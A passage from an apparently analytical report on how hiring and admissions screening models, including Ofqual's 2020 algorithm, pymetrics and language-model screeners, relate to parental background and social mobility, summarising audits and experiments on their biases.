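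They then simulated an economy in which every man faced the same entry costs, and the share who followed their fathers into the same occupation fell from 8.4% to 3%. Earnings mobility rose by a third according to the abstract, or by almost 30% according to the body of the paper. The father's occupation accounted for 26% of earnings persistence. Sons of the lowest-paid fathers gained 4.1 places in the earnings ranking, while sons of the highest-paid fathers lost 4.6. Total earnings barely changed, because newcomers to white-collar occupations pushed down pay there.

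This is about twice the Canadian remainder, but the two estimates are compatible. Most people in an occupation are spread over many firms, so a barrier to becoming a doctor shows up in the Canadian data partly as education and partly as differences between co-workers. The Swedish discount also covers much more than selection, including information about the work, contacts, favouritism and a taste for the father's trade. Almgren and colleagues have some evidence that taste isn't the whole explanation. When a father's occupation was shrinking for reasons unrelated to the family, his son was less likely to follow him and went on to earn more. But an admissions model can't lower the barrier for a son who never thinks of studying medicine.

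In the previous section's example, more accurate screening that also ended favouritism left persistence unchanged if the weight on parental income, γ, was about 0.2. Favouritism would account for 17% of the IGE in that example if γ were 0.08, and 26% if γ were 0.13. So even if the Canadian remainder, the connections or the Swedish occupation effect were entirely favouritism, γ would be below 0.2, and the more accurate screening would lower mobility on balance. However, the example's other numbers are invented, and Canada and Sweden are more mobile than the United States, where favouritism may be stronger.

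### Moving students between colleges

Colleges may offer more room for change than employers, because a degree affects so much of later life. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues linked American tax records to scores on the SAT and ACT entrance tests for people born between 1980 and 1982, and simulated two ways of reallocating them among existing colleges.

The first scenario, called income-neutral, filled each place with a random student who had the same test score, race and home state as the actual student. Parental income then affected who went where only through its effect on test scores. The second, called need-affirmative, also treated students from the poorest fifth of families as if they had scored 160 points higher, and gave a smaller bonus to those from middle-income families. The 160-point bonus is roughly the advantage that elite private colleges give the children of their own graduates.

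| | Poorest fifth: chance of reaching top fifth of earners | Richest fifth: same chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 18.2% | 40.2% | 22.0 points |
| Income-neutral | 19.5% | 38.3% | 18.8 points |
| Need-affirmative | 20.8% | 37.0% | 16.2 points |

The correlation between parents' and children's income ranks fell by 15% in the first simulation and 25% in the second. The second had a larger effect because it moved poor students into colleges that raise earnings more, while the first mostly moved them between similar colleges.

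The results depend heavily on how much of the difference in earnings between colleges' graduates is caused by the colleges themselves, since graduates of a selective college might have done as well elsewhere. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues compared students with the same scores, race and parental income, then added controls for high school and for the colleges to which students had sent their scores, a sign of ambition that admissions data often miss. At least 80% of the earnings differences remained, so they assumed that 80% were causal. In their simulation, need-affirmative admissions would reduce persistence by 33% if all of the differences were causal, by about 17% if half were, and not at all if none were. They also assumed that a college's effect on earnings would stay the same if its mix of students changed.

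Both simulations also hold college attendance fixed, so they don't cover the part of persistence across generations that comes from the gap between people who go to college and those who don't. Hendricks, Koreshkova and Leukhina (2024) used an economic model to study a policy similar to the second one, admitting low-income students at the same rate as richer students with better credentials. They too found that it substantially raises mobility.

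An admissions model could bring about only part of these changes. The income-neutral simulation removes every difference between equally qualified rich and poor students, including differences in whether they apply and accept an offer. The need-affirmative simulation requires a university to decide to favor poor applicants, and a model trained to predict grades would not add that preference.

### Twelve colleges with a large effect on the elite

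The clearest evidence on admissions decisions themselves comes from the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, report that children from the richest 1% of families are more than twice as likely to attend one as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Two thirds of the gap comes from higher admission rates, and the rest from differences in who applies and who accepts an offer.

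According to the 2023 version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman), highly selective public universities, by contrast, admit rich and poor applicants with equal scores at nearly the same rate. Differences in attendance arise there because children of the top 1% are 62% more likely to apply. If the same holds at the public university Nina applies to, a model that treated applicants with equal scores equally would change little there.

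To estimate the effect of attending an Ivy-Plus college, the economists compared waitlisted applicants who eventually got in with those who did not. This works if the final choice from the waitlist is close to random, for instance because the orchestra needed an oboist. If the applicants chosen by one college were stronger candidates, they would also have been more likely to get into others, but the economists found that they were not. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, though the estimate in the 2023 version was 60%. It also nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

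Attending one of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had little effect on average earnings, so these colleges can strongly affect who reaches the top without changing the intergenerational elasticity (IGE) much. They enrol fewer than 1% of American college students, and Chetty, Deming and Friedman warn that changing their admissions can't raise mobility substantially on its own. The main effect would be on who holds power, since their graduates include a quarter of US senators and three quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the last half-century.

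The richest applicants' advantage in admission to Ivy-Plus colleges comes from three practices: preferring the children of graduates, giving weight to non-academic credentials, and recruiting athletes. None of the factors these practices reward predicts better results after college, whereas test scores and academic credentials do. A model trained on these colleges' past admissions decisions would therefore learn to favour the rich, while one trained on later success would be much less likely to. Ending the three practices would raise the share of students from the bottom 95% of family incomes by 8.8 percentage points, according to the published paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026). That is about 145 more students in a typical Ivy-Plus class.

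### How far a screening model could move the IGE

If the IGE is 0.40 and the Canadian share applies, hiring models that doubled the unexplained 13% would raise the IGE to about 0.45, and models that eliminated it would lower the IGE to about 0.35. If admissions also became income-neutral, and the 15% reduction applied to everybody, the IGE could fall to about 0.30. That is close to the lowest it could go without deliberate preferences for poor applicants, and it is too optimistic because the two reductions overlap (a better college leads to a better firm) and the 15% includes changes in who applies.

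Realistic changes are smaller. If models screened applicants for half of all jobs and removed half of the unexplained part in those jobs, the IGE would fall from 0.40 to 0.39. Researchers would be unlikely to detect this change, because different methods of estimating the IGE from the same data give results that differ by far more. The fourth position looks right about the models that employers and universities would plausibly adopt in the near future, if those models don't change applications or the rewards for skill.

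Three developments would widen the range. A model might affect which job people get inside a firm, where about a third of persistence remains unexplained. Universities might use a model to give places to the poor applicants who would gain most from them, which reduced persistence by 25% instead of 15% in the need-affirmative simulation. More accurate screening might also change how much skill is worth throughout the labour market.

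The last of these could have the largest effect. The decompositions divide up persistence under current pay differences, so they can't put an upper limit on the effect of a change in those differences. Much of the rise from 0.27 to 0.42 in the previous section's example would appear in the worker part of a decomposition, and an analyst might easily attribute it to upbringing.

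## What audits of admissions models show about parental background

As with hiring, an admissions model should be compared with the method it replaced, usually a group of human readers, an exam or a test-score cut-off. Human readers do not always help poor applicants. In 2006 the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adopted holistic review, in which readers weigh the whole application. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* reports that admission rates then fell in every racial and ethnic group for applicants with high SAT scores whose parents had low incomes and little education. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* cites a study of Oxford in which reviewers' unconscious bias led to disproportionately high admission rates for the professional class.

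The audits examine how parental background relates to applicants' scores and how those scores relate to admission. They do not follow applicants into work.

### England's grading algorithm of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which pupils take at 18 and on which English universities base most of their offers. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Research had found that teachers tend to be optimistic about grades, so in April and May Ofqual tested ways of standardising them and chose an algorithm that kept the teachers' rankings but could override their grades. The grades teachers submitted in June would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Ofqual's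 *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the algorithm step by step.

For each school, subject and grade, the algorithm calculated P, the share of pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils who reached the grade in the previous three years.
- p is the share that national patterns would predict for those past pupils, given their results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
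- q is the same prediction for the pupils of 2020.
- r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results were on record, using the lower of the past and present figures.

Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils taking a subject in 2020. In earlier years, 42.7% of its pupils got a B or better. Based on national patterns, the predicted shares were 38.3% for those earlier pupils and 43.7% for the 2020 pupils, who had better GCSE results. With r at 0.89, the new share is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, or 17 of the 35 pupils. The pupil whom teachers ranked 17th gets a B and the 18th gets a C, whatever grades the teachers proposed. A final step moved some pupils near a grade boundary up or down to bring national results into line.

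Parental background enters mainly through c, the school's past results, which partly reflect the families it serves. Suppose 2% of a school's past pupils got an A* and this year's 20 pupils have GCSE results similar to theirs. The formula gives this year's group 0.4 of an A*, which rounds to zero. Unless the formula's last step raises the grade, even the best pupil the school has ever had gets an A, whereas an exam would have let that pupil earn an A*.

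Ofqual judged that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups, so it used teachers' grades where a school had about five pupils or fewer in a subject, and blended them with the model's grades for groups of up to about fifteen. It expected this to inflate results, but thought it would be worse to lower the grades of larger groups to compensate. The inflation was concentrated in subjects that few pupils take. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 10.4 in classical subjects, compared with 0.5 in psychology and 0.2 in sociology. Fee-charging independent schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by just under 5 points, compared with about 2 at comprehensives, the state schools that take pupils of all abilities.

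The results are less one-sided when pupils are compared by their own backgrounds. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into thirds by how deprived their neighbourhood is. For each grade, the table shows the percentage of the least deprived third who reached it minus the percentage of the most deprived third, in percentage points.

| Grade | Exams, 2018 | Exams, 2019 | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Algorithm, 2020 |
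|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| A or above | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| B or above | 9.8 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| C or above | 7.1 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

Compared with the exams it replaced, the algorithm left the gap about the same or slightly narrower. Compared with the teachers' grades, it narrowed the gap at A and widened it at C. The share of pupils reaching at least a C fell by 10.4 percentage points in the most deprived third and 8.3 in the least deprived. Ofqual warns against reading much into that difference, because research suggests teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils by more. The figures cover only pupils with a neighbourhood score on record, which probably leaves out many at independent schools, where the small-class rule helped most.

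Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, and on these averages that is reasonable. But the formula was designed to reproduce each school's past results, so we would expect gaps between groups to stay stable, and stable gaps don't show what happened to unusual pupils. The algorithm gave 39% of entries a lower grade than the teacher had proposed. In tests on 2019 data, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects, but a difference of one grade can lose a pupil a university place. The pupils who matter most for mobility may be the few who do far better than anyone expected of their school, and the method was worst at identifying them.

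After protests, each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The algorithm had raised only about 2% of teachers' grades, so the final results were close to the teachers' column in the table. The gap was therefore wider than in 2019 at the top grades, which selective universities ask for, and narrower at C.

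### Formulas that use the applicant's school

France's national platform for applying to higher education, Parcoursup, lets each course rank its own applicants. Some courses have used formulas that take account of the applicant's school. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course multiplies average marks by 1.05 for applicants from a school with strong past results and by 0.95 for those from a school with weak ones. If two applicants, one from each school, both average 14 out of 20, they score 14.7 and 13.3. The second would have needed an average of about 15.5 to match the first.

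If teachers at the weaker lycée mark generously, a 14 from there reflects weaker work than a 14 from elsewhere, and adjusting for the school makes the ranking more accurate on average. But the adjustment applies to every pupil at the school, including those whose teachers mark strictly. It is milder than the English method in that it sets no limit on how many pupils from one school can do well.

Whether Parcoursup gives parental background more weight than the earlier system did depends on the course. Before Parcoursup opened in 2018, some oversubscribed university courses chose among applicants by lottery, which gives no weight to parental background once people have applied. Any ranking by marks gives it some weight, and taking the applicant's school into account usually adds more. The change was smaller for selective courses that already ranked applicants on their school records.

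### Early models trained on past decisions

The English and French formulas used school results. Other systems have learned directly from an institution's past choices, as in the entrenchment argument. In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applications with a program that it had built from its own admission files. The staff who made those earlier decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). A medical journal remarked at the time that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The case provides no direct evidence about parents' income.

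The University of Texas at Austin used a similar system, GRADE, to predict graduate admission decisions. Reviewers had to check applicants with very high or very low scores and could spend most of their time on the uncertain ones, according to Lee, Harvey and colleagues. The university abandoned GRADE in 2020 after widespread concern that it was reinforcing historical biases. Any bias GRADE picked up from past decisions could harm low scorers most, because a reviewer who expects to reject someone has little reason to look for strengths the score didn't reflect.

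Past decisions, even unprejudiced ones, are also imperfect labels because whether a college admits someone depends on who else applied that year. Suppose a college wants at least 50 students whose parents did not go to college. In a year when few apply, it admits some whom it would turn down the next year, when many do. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, prove that a model which scores each applicant separately against a fixed cut-off cannot represent any process with a limited number of places. Ranking the scores and taking the top ones helps only if the college itself chooses from a single ranking, which a college that balances its class does not. In data from New York City's high school admissions, they found that predictions got worse as the applicant pool became less like the one in the training data. They did not examine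 parental background, but a university that starts recruiting at schools like Nina's changes its pool in this way, so its old model may be least reliable for the applicants it is trying to reach.

### What test scores and essays reveal

Many selective American colleges used to sort applications by SAT or ACT score before anyone read them. During the pandemic, most of them stopped requiring the tests, and some began using models built on the rest of the application. The relevant comparison for those models is therefore a test score.

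Test scores are more closely correlated with family income than school grades are. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) used published research to create realistic applicants for an experiment described below, setting the correlation with household income at about 0.4 for SAT scores and 0.15 for grades. If incomes and scores follow bell curves, an applicant whose family income is one standard deviation above average has a 17% chance of an SAT score in the top tenth, compared with 3% for an applicant one standard deviation below. For grades, the figures are 13% and 7%. A college that ranked applicants by grades alone would therefore admit more poor applicants than one that ranked them by SAT scores alone.

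In 2004 the economist Jesse Rothstein concluded from University of California records that standard studies overstated the SAT's contribution to predicting first-year grades by 150%. If a standard study credited the SAT with 10 points of predictive power, he would credit it with only 4. The studies had left out students' backgrounds and the make-up of their schools, which the test was partly measuring. A model that gives the SAT a large weight may therefore be giving much of that weight to the kind of school an applicant attended.

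But the SAT may still be fairer than the criteria that replace it. Lee, Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that test scores help colleges find qualified applicants from under-represented groups and may be less biased than more subjective parts of an application. At the Ivy-Plus colleges, as the previous section described, test scores predicted later success, unlike the non-academic credentials that favoured the rich.

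Essays are one of the subjective parts of an application. Sociologist AJ Alvero and colleagues found that even simple language-processing models could tell apart essays by students from different income levels. Their later study of applications to the University of California found that essay content was more strongly related to household income than SAT scores were. Dropping the test and relying more on essays could therefore increase the weight on parental background. A model like the one Virginia Tech announced, which scores essays alongside human readers, would add to the problem only if it gave more credit than the readers do to features associated with income. Comparing its scores with theirs at different levels of family income would show whether it does.

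### A learned score in place of the SAT

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, compared a model with the test-based rule it might replace. A selective American university had used SAT and ACT scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff read every application but started with the top pool. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle, without SAT or ACT scores, to predict which applicants the university had admitted. They then used it to form a top pool of the same size from the remaining 2,650 applications.

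The model's top pool contained 91.9% of the applicants the university later admitted, compared with 82.5% for the test-based pool. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims reported results for legacy applicants, who are the children of the university's graduates, but not for low-income or first-generation applicants. "Under-represented minority" in the table is the university's category for racial and ethnic groups with a low share of places.

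| Group of applicants | Legacy | Under-represented minority |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test data | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Top pool, test-based rule | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| Top pool, model | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Top pool, model without sensitive data | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Admitted class | 9.1% | 26.9% |

The legacy percentages imply that about 80 of the 2,650 applicants were legacies. The test-based rule put about 54 of them (68%) in the top pool, and the model put in about 75 (94%). The model had learned from a university that admitted roughly 35% of its legacy applicants and 12% of applicants overall. Legacies' higher admission rate may partly reflect stronger applications, or more legacies applying through the early round, in which the university admitted a much larger share. Whatever the reason, the model favoured the children of graduates more than the test had and less than the final decisions did.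 It also raised the minority share of the top pool well above the test-based rule's, so it widened access for minority applicants while narrowing it for non-legacies.

The fourth row of the table tests a common proposal for making models fair, which is to hide sensitive information from them. The researchers removed race, sex, family income, parents' education, first-generation status and several other facts, but not legacy status. The minority share of the top pool fell by more than a third, while the legacy share did not change. The university's readers had apparently used some of the removed information to favour minority applicants, so removing it ended that help but left a preference for graduates' children in place. An auditor who checked only that the model ignored parental income and education would have approved it.

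Since a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling, American colleges can no longer use race in this way. To study the consequences, Lee, Harvey and colleagues removed race from a similar ranking model and found that the top-ranked pool became less diverse without becoming meaningfully stronger academically. The ruling did not cover parents' income or education, so colleges can still use those.

### Whether reviewers follow the score

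A score that favours some applicants affects mobility only if it affects who gets in, which seems likely when many applicants are hard to tell apart. Lee, Harvey and colleagues ranked applicants using models that differed only in small details of how they were built. Under any one admissions policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%. If the displayed score or the reading order influenced reviewers, many places would depend on these arbitrary differences between models.

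Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied the 2022 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy to predict admission, one on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years' decisions. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each applicant, chosen at random.

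Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The effect could easily be zero, and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The experiment rules out an average effect of much more than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one extra point would still raise their chances by a quarter. Among first-generation applicants, whose parents did not complete college, the estimate was 0.52 points with a standard error of 0.88, which is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

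Still, this response is weaker than the one in Cowgill's hiring experiment, where screeners agreed with the model far more often once they knew its recommendation. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Its officers were also experienced readers and had recommendation letters that the models lacked. The score might matter more in an office with less time or a firmer rule. The design can't show what the officers would have done without a score, because every applicant had one.

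Both models rated first-generation applicants above others on average, contrary to what the entrenchment argument would predict. The model trained on one year of data gave them 5.7 and others 5.4, and the model trained on two years gave them 6.2 and others 5.3. The models learned this from the university's past decisions, presumably because its readers had given such applicants credit for their circumstances. A model can therefore learn a preference for modest backgrounds from past decisions as easily as a preference for wealthy ones. Adding an earlier year of training data tripled the first-generation lead, from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. Lee, Alvero and colleagues suggest that admission of these applicants depends more on institutional priorities, which vary from year to year.

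### Language models that follow instructions

An admissions office can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge an applicant, without training a model on past decisions. Nghiem and colleagues tested how four openly available models (Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) treat parental background when used this way. They generated 30,000 synthetic applicants whose grades, test scores and activities were related to family income roughly as they are in reality. Each profile also included four signs of background: the home ZIP code, whether the school was public or private, whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend college, and whether they qualified for an application fee waiver, which colleges give to poorer families. The prompt told the model that it was on the admissions committee at one of 60 real colleges and asked it to admit or reject the applicant.

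Llama rejected almost everyone when it had to answer without giving reasons. The other three models favoured poorer applicants, even after the researchers controlled for academic and extracurricular performance. When the prompt gave only a rough range for the college's acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.9 and 5.9, depending on the model. That would raise an applicant's chance from 15% to between 25% and 51%. At the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of top performers from the most disadvantaged fifth, more than four times the share it admitted from the most advantaged fifth.

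The models favored applicants whose profiles stated hardship, but less direct signs of background slightly favored wealthier applicants. Each step up through the five income groups of ZIP codes raised the odds by 3% to 8%, and applicants from private schools did a little better than those from public ones. This difference between stated hardship and indirect signs may help explain why evidence on language models can seem contradictory. In the study that Xiao cites, language models gave most of the careers they invented to graduates of elite institutions, and nothing in that task mentioned hardship. An office that hid the fee waiver and first-generation boxes to make the model neutral could leave it with only the indirect signs, which slightly favor wealthier applicants.

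Nghiem and colleagues then asked for a short explanation with each decision on a tenth of the original sample. The preference for poorer applicants generally shrank but remained. Requiring an explanation reversed many decisions, and reversals from reject to admit were more common for disadvantaged applicants. Of the explanations they analysed, 67% mentioned first-generation status and 5% mentioned ZIP code. This fits the pattern in the decisions, although a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

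Models fitted to past admissions learn to reproduce a particular college's choices, including any faults in them. These language models behave differently because nobody had adjusted them to any college's records. Their behaviour comes from general text, some of which presumably discusses fairness in admissions, and from later training in which developers reward answers that people approve of. It also depends on the prompt. When the prompt stated the college's exact acceptance rate, the share of applicants that Gemma admitted to moderately selective colleges fell from 74% to 33%. If an office fine-tuned a language model on its own past decisions, the model would behave much like a fitted one.

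These results do not show that language models would widen access. The models favored first-generation and low-income applicants much more strongly than real admissions do, and Nghiem and colleagues describe real admissions as often working against these applicants. The models also sometimes turned down strong applicants because they showed no sign of hardship, a practice not recommended in holistic review. A college that saw such results would probably change the prompt or stop using the model. The synthetic profiles contained no essays or recommendation letters, where wealthier families may have an advantage that a language model would reward.

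The four models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and dated from 2024. The models available to admissions offices in late 2026 are far more capable and were trained differently, so their preferences could be weaker, stronger or reversed. Since the applicants are synthetic and the code is public, a college can repeat the experiment on the model it plans to use. It could also run its own past applications through the model with and without the fee waiver and compare the decisions. It would need to repeat these tests whenever the supplier updated the model or somebody reworded the prompt, because either change could alter how much parental background counts.

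## What audits of hiring models show about parental background

Universities often ask applicants about their parents' income and college attendance, so an auditor can compare an admissions model's scores across family backgrounds. Employers seldom ask, so the largest audit of a working hiring model tested for racial gaps, and the evidence on parental background comes from experiments that vary clues to it, such as an applicant's hobbies or university.

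### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks, and the software did not read their CVs. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of those who applied for a position. A person was unlikely to read the other applications, because each position drew about 2,400 on average.

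The model therefore learns to score applicants by how closely they resemble existing staff. If a firm's staff come mostly from prosperous families, and people from such families play the games differently, the model will favour applicants from those families. The audit has no data on whether they play differently. An advantage of the games is that they leave out the school names and hobbies that act as proxies for family background in a CV.

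Bommasani and colleagues applied the test that American regulators use for hiring, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, the result counts as adverse impact, which can prompt an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended about 40,800 more of their applications.

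Pooling could hide a gap by parental background in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people from richer families and 1,000 from poorer ones apply for an analyst's job, and the same numbers apply for a warehouse job. A vendor's model recommends 60% of the richer group and 40% of the poorer group for the analyst's job, and 40% and 60% for the warehouse job. Both groups have an overall rate of 50%, but the model has steered the richer group towards the better-paid job. The results by race lean in this direction. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, 14.7% of management positions and 13.9% of business and finance positions, compared with 7.3% in office support and 3.1% in sales. Some of these categories are small (management has 34 positions).

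Race is a poor stand-in for parental background, however. Black families in the United States have lower incomes on average, so a model that rejects Black applicants probably rejects some poor ones. But a model might also recommend Black and white applicants at the same rate while favouring the children of graduates within each group. Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. The audit also can't show whether the recruiters whom the software replaced would have chosen differently, and the access position depends on that.

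### Rejection by every employer

Monoculture occurs when many employers or universities rely on the same model or vendor. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of American employers use AI screening tools, most of them from the same few vendors, and that companies receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. The fear is that a person who gets a low score from one vendor's tool will get a low score at every firm that uses it.

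In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation from any of them, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each decision were an independent draw at the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% of people would fail all four times and about 0.02% would fail all ten. Bommasani and colleagues built a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate of total rejection exceeded it at every number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them. Another is that 42 of its models served more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model got the same score twice.

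For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, total rejection was no more common than independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support for blaming the vendor than it seems, because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so none had a lasting weakness for different employers to notice. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate will fail repeatedly even if every firm uses a different method. The audit had no measure of its real applicants' quality, so it can't show how much of the excess in total rejections comes from sharing a vendor.

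In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, though a recommendation only moves an applicant on to a recruiter. But people apply for few jobs. If they applied only where people with overlapping applications had applied, they would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

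Repeated rejection can do lasting damage, because long unemployment uses up savings and lowers the chance of later interviews. The individual feedback loop described earlier then makes the model's low score more accurate than it was. Family money reduces this damage, since someone whose parents pay the rent can keep applying. So even if a vendor's model rejected rich and poor applicants equally often, the poor ones might be harmed more.

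### Is one shared model worse than many different ones?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that candidates are mostly no more likely to end up without a job when firms share a ranking. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way, because once one firm hires its top candidate, the next firm using the same ranking hires the runner-up. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out in both cases, which is two of the six possible shared rankings or 12 of the 36 combinations of two separate rankings.

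Hedden and Raghavan also argue that whether a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on what one assumes about the models. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. It seems much more likely that one shared model would be biased against a group than that 90 separate models all would be. But with separate models, a candidate who comes second on every list gets no job, even if no model is biased against them. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one ranking produces all the outcomes.

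These points are sound for a single round of hiring, and they usefully clarify that the 4% figure does not mean monoculture put 4% of people out of work. They are less reassuring over a career. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 one-year jobs in each of three years. A shared model that never changes leaves the same ten people out every time. If every firm drew its own random ranking each year, a given person would have a one in a thousand chance of missing out all three times. Ten people are out of work each year in both cases, but with the shared model the damage accumulates for the same ten.

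The effect of hiring models on social mobility depends less on how many models there are than on what their mistakes have in common. Ninety models that all score graduates of elite universities higher would reject much the same people as one such model. A single model would be unfair to individuals but would not tie children's incomes more closely to their parents' if its mistakes were unrelated to parental background.

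Hedden and Raghavan concede that several different models together judge people better than one model of the same quality, and that a single model tends to favour familiar types of candidate over untried ones. Combining the models into one could recover the benefits of variety, though they doubt that firms could easily do this.

### Hobbies and universities

*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to parental background. The researchers kept skills and experience fixed in real anonymised CVs and varied other details, including the status of the candidate's university and hobbies. A committee of three AI agents, all running on the same language model, screened each CV, and a second committee of three made the final decision on those that passed. The researchers repeated this with three models.

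The table shows the difference in hire rates, in percentage points. A positive number means the committees hired candidates with high-status hobbies, or from top-tier universities, at a higher rate than those with low-status hobbies, or from bottom-tier universities.

| Model | Job | High-status hobbies | Top-tier university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | HR manager | +2.3 | +0.2 |
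| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Java developer | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | HR manager | −3.6 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Java developer | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | HR manager | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Java developer | +3.0 | +5.1 |

The effect of hobbies changes direction between models and, for Qwen, between jobs. With about 2,000 CVs in each group, gaps of less than two percentage points could easily be chance. In the university column, hire rates are always higher for the top tier, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's overall tests. The scores behind the decisions were significantly higher for top-tier candidates, by 0.14 to 0.32 points on a ten-point scale.

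The small gaps in hiring may partly reflect the high share of candidates the committees hired. In a follow-up test they hired about 93%, and at that rate a slightly lower score rarely keeps anyone from getting a job. The same difference would matter more if an employer were filling 20 places from 2,000 applicants, because it would be choosing among the highest scores.

That follow-up tested whether instructions reduce unfairness. A general reminder to avoid bias slightly increased the researchers' overall measure of unfairness. Detailed instructions aimed at the problems they had found cut it by 72%, but helped least with the tendency to treat proxies as evidence of ability.

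*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that changed only names and colleges. Twelve language models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10, using 400 pairs from 40 occupations. College names affected the scores in more occupations than gender or race did. In Llama 3.1 they did so in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version, so an employer that updated its software could have increased the bias without knowing.

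The direction of the difference also varied here. In one set of occupations, the first Llama model rated graduates of historically Black colleges almost half a point above Ivy League graduates, while the first Yi model rated them more than a quarter of a point below. GPT-4o rated the two groups almost the same. The published estimates compare the Ivy League with historically Black colleges and women's colleges. They omit the comparison with the lesser-known colleges in the experiment, which would be the most informative one about parental background.

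In the largest experiment on university prestige, described in the conference paper *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, several language models chose among invented candidates using 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The candidates differed in gender, grades and the prestige of their university. An elite degree helped candidates, but it helped women less than men. The coefficient for this difference is −0.066. If it is on the usual log-odds scale, the degree multiplied the odds of selection by a factor about 6% smaller for women than for men. Women's odds were also 35% lower than men's. The published abstract doesn't give the size of the elite-degree advantage itself, so we can't tell from it how much the models would reward parents who got their child into such a university.

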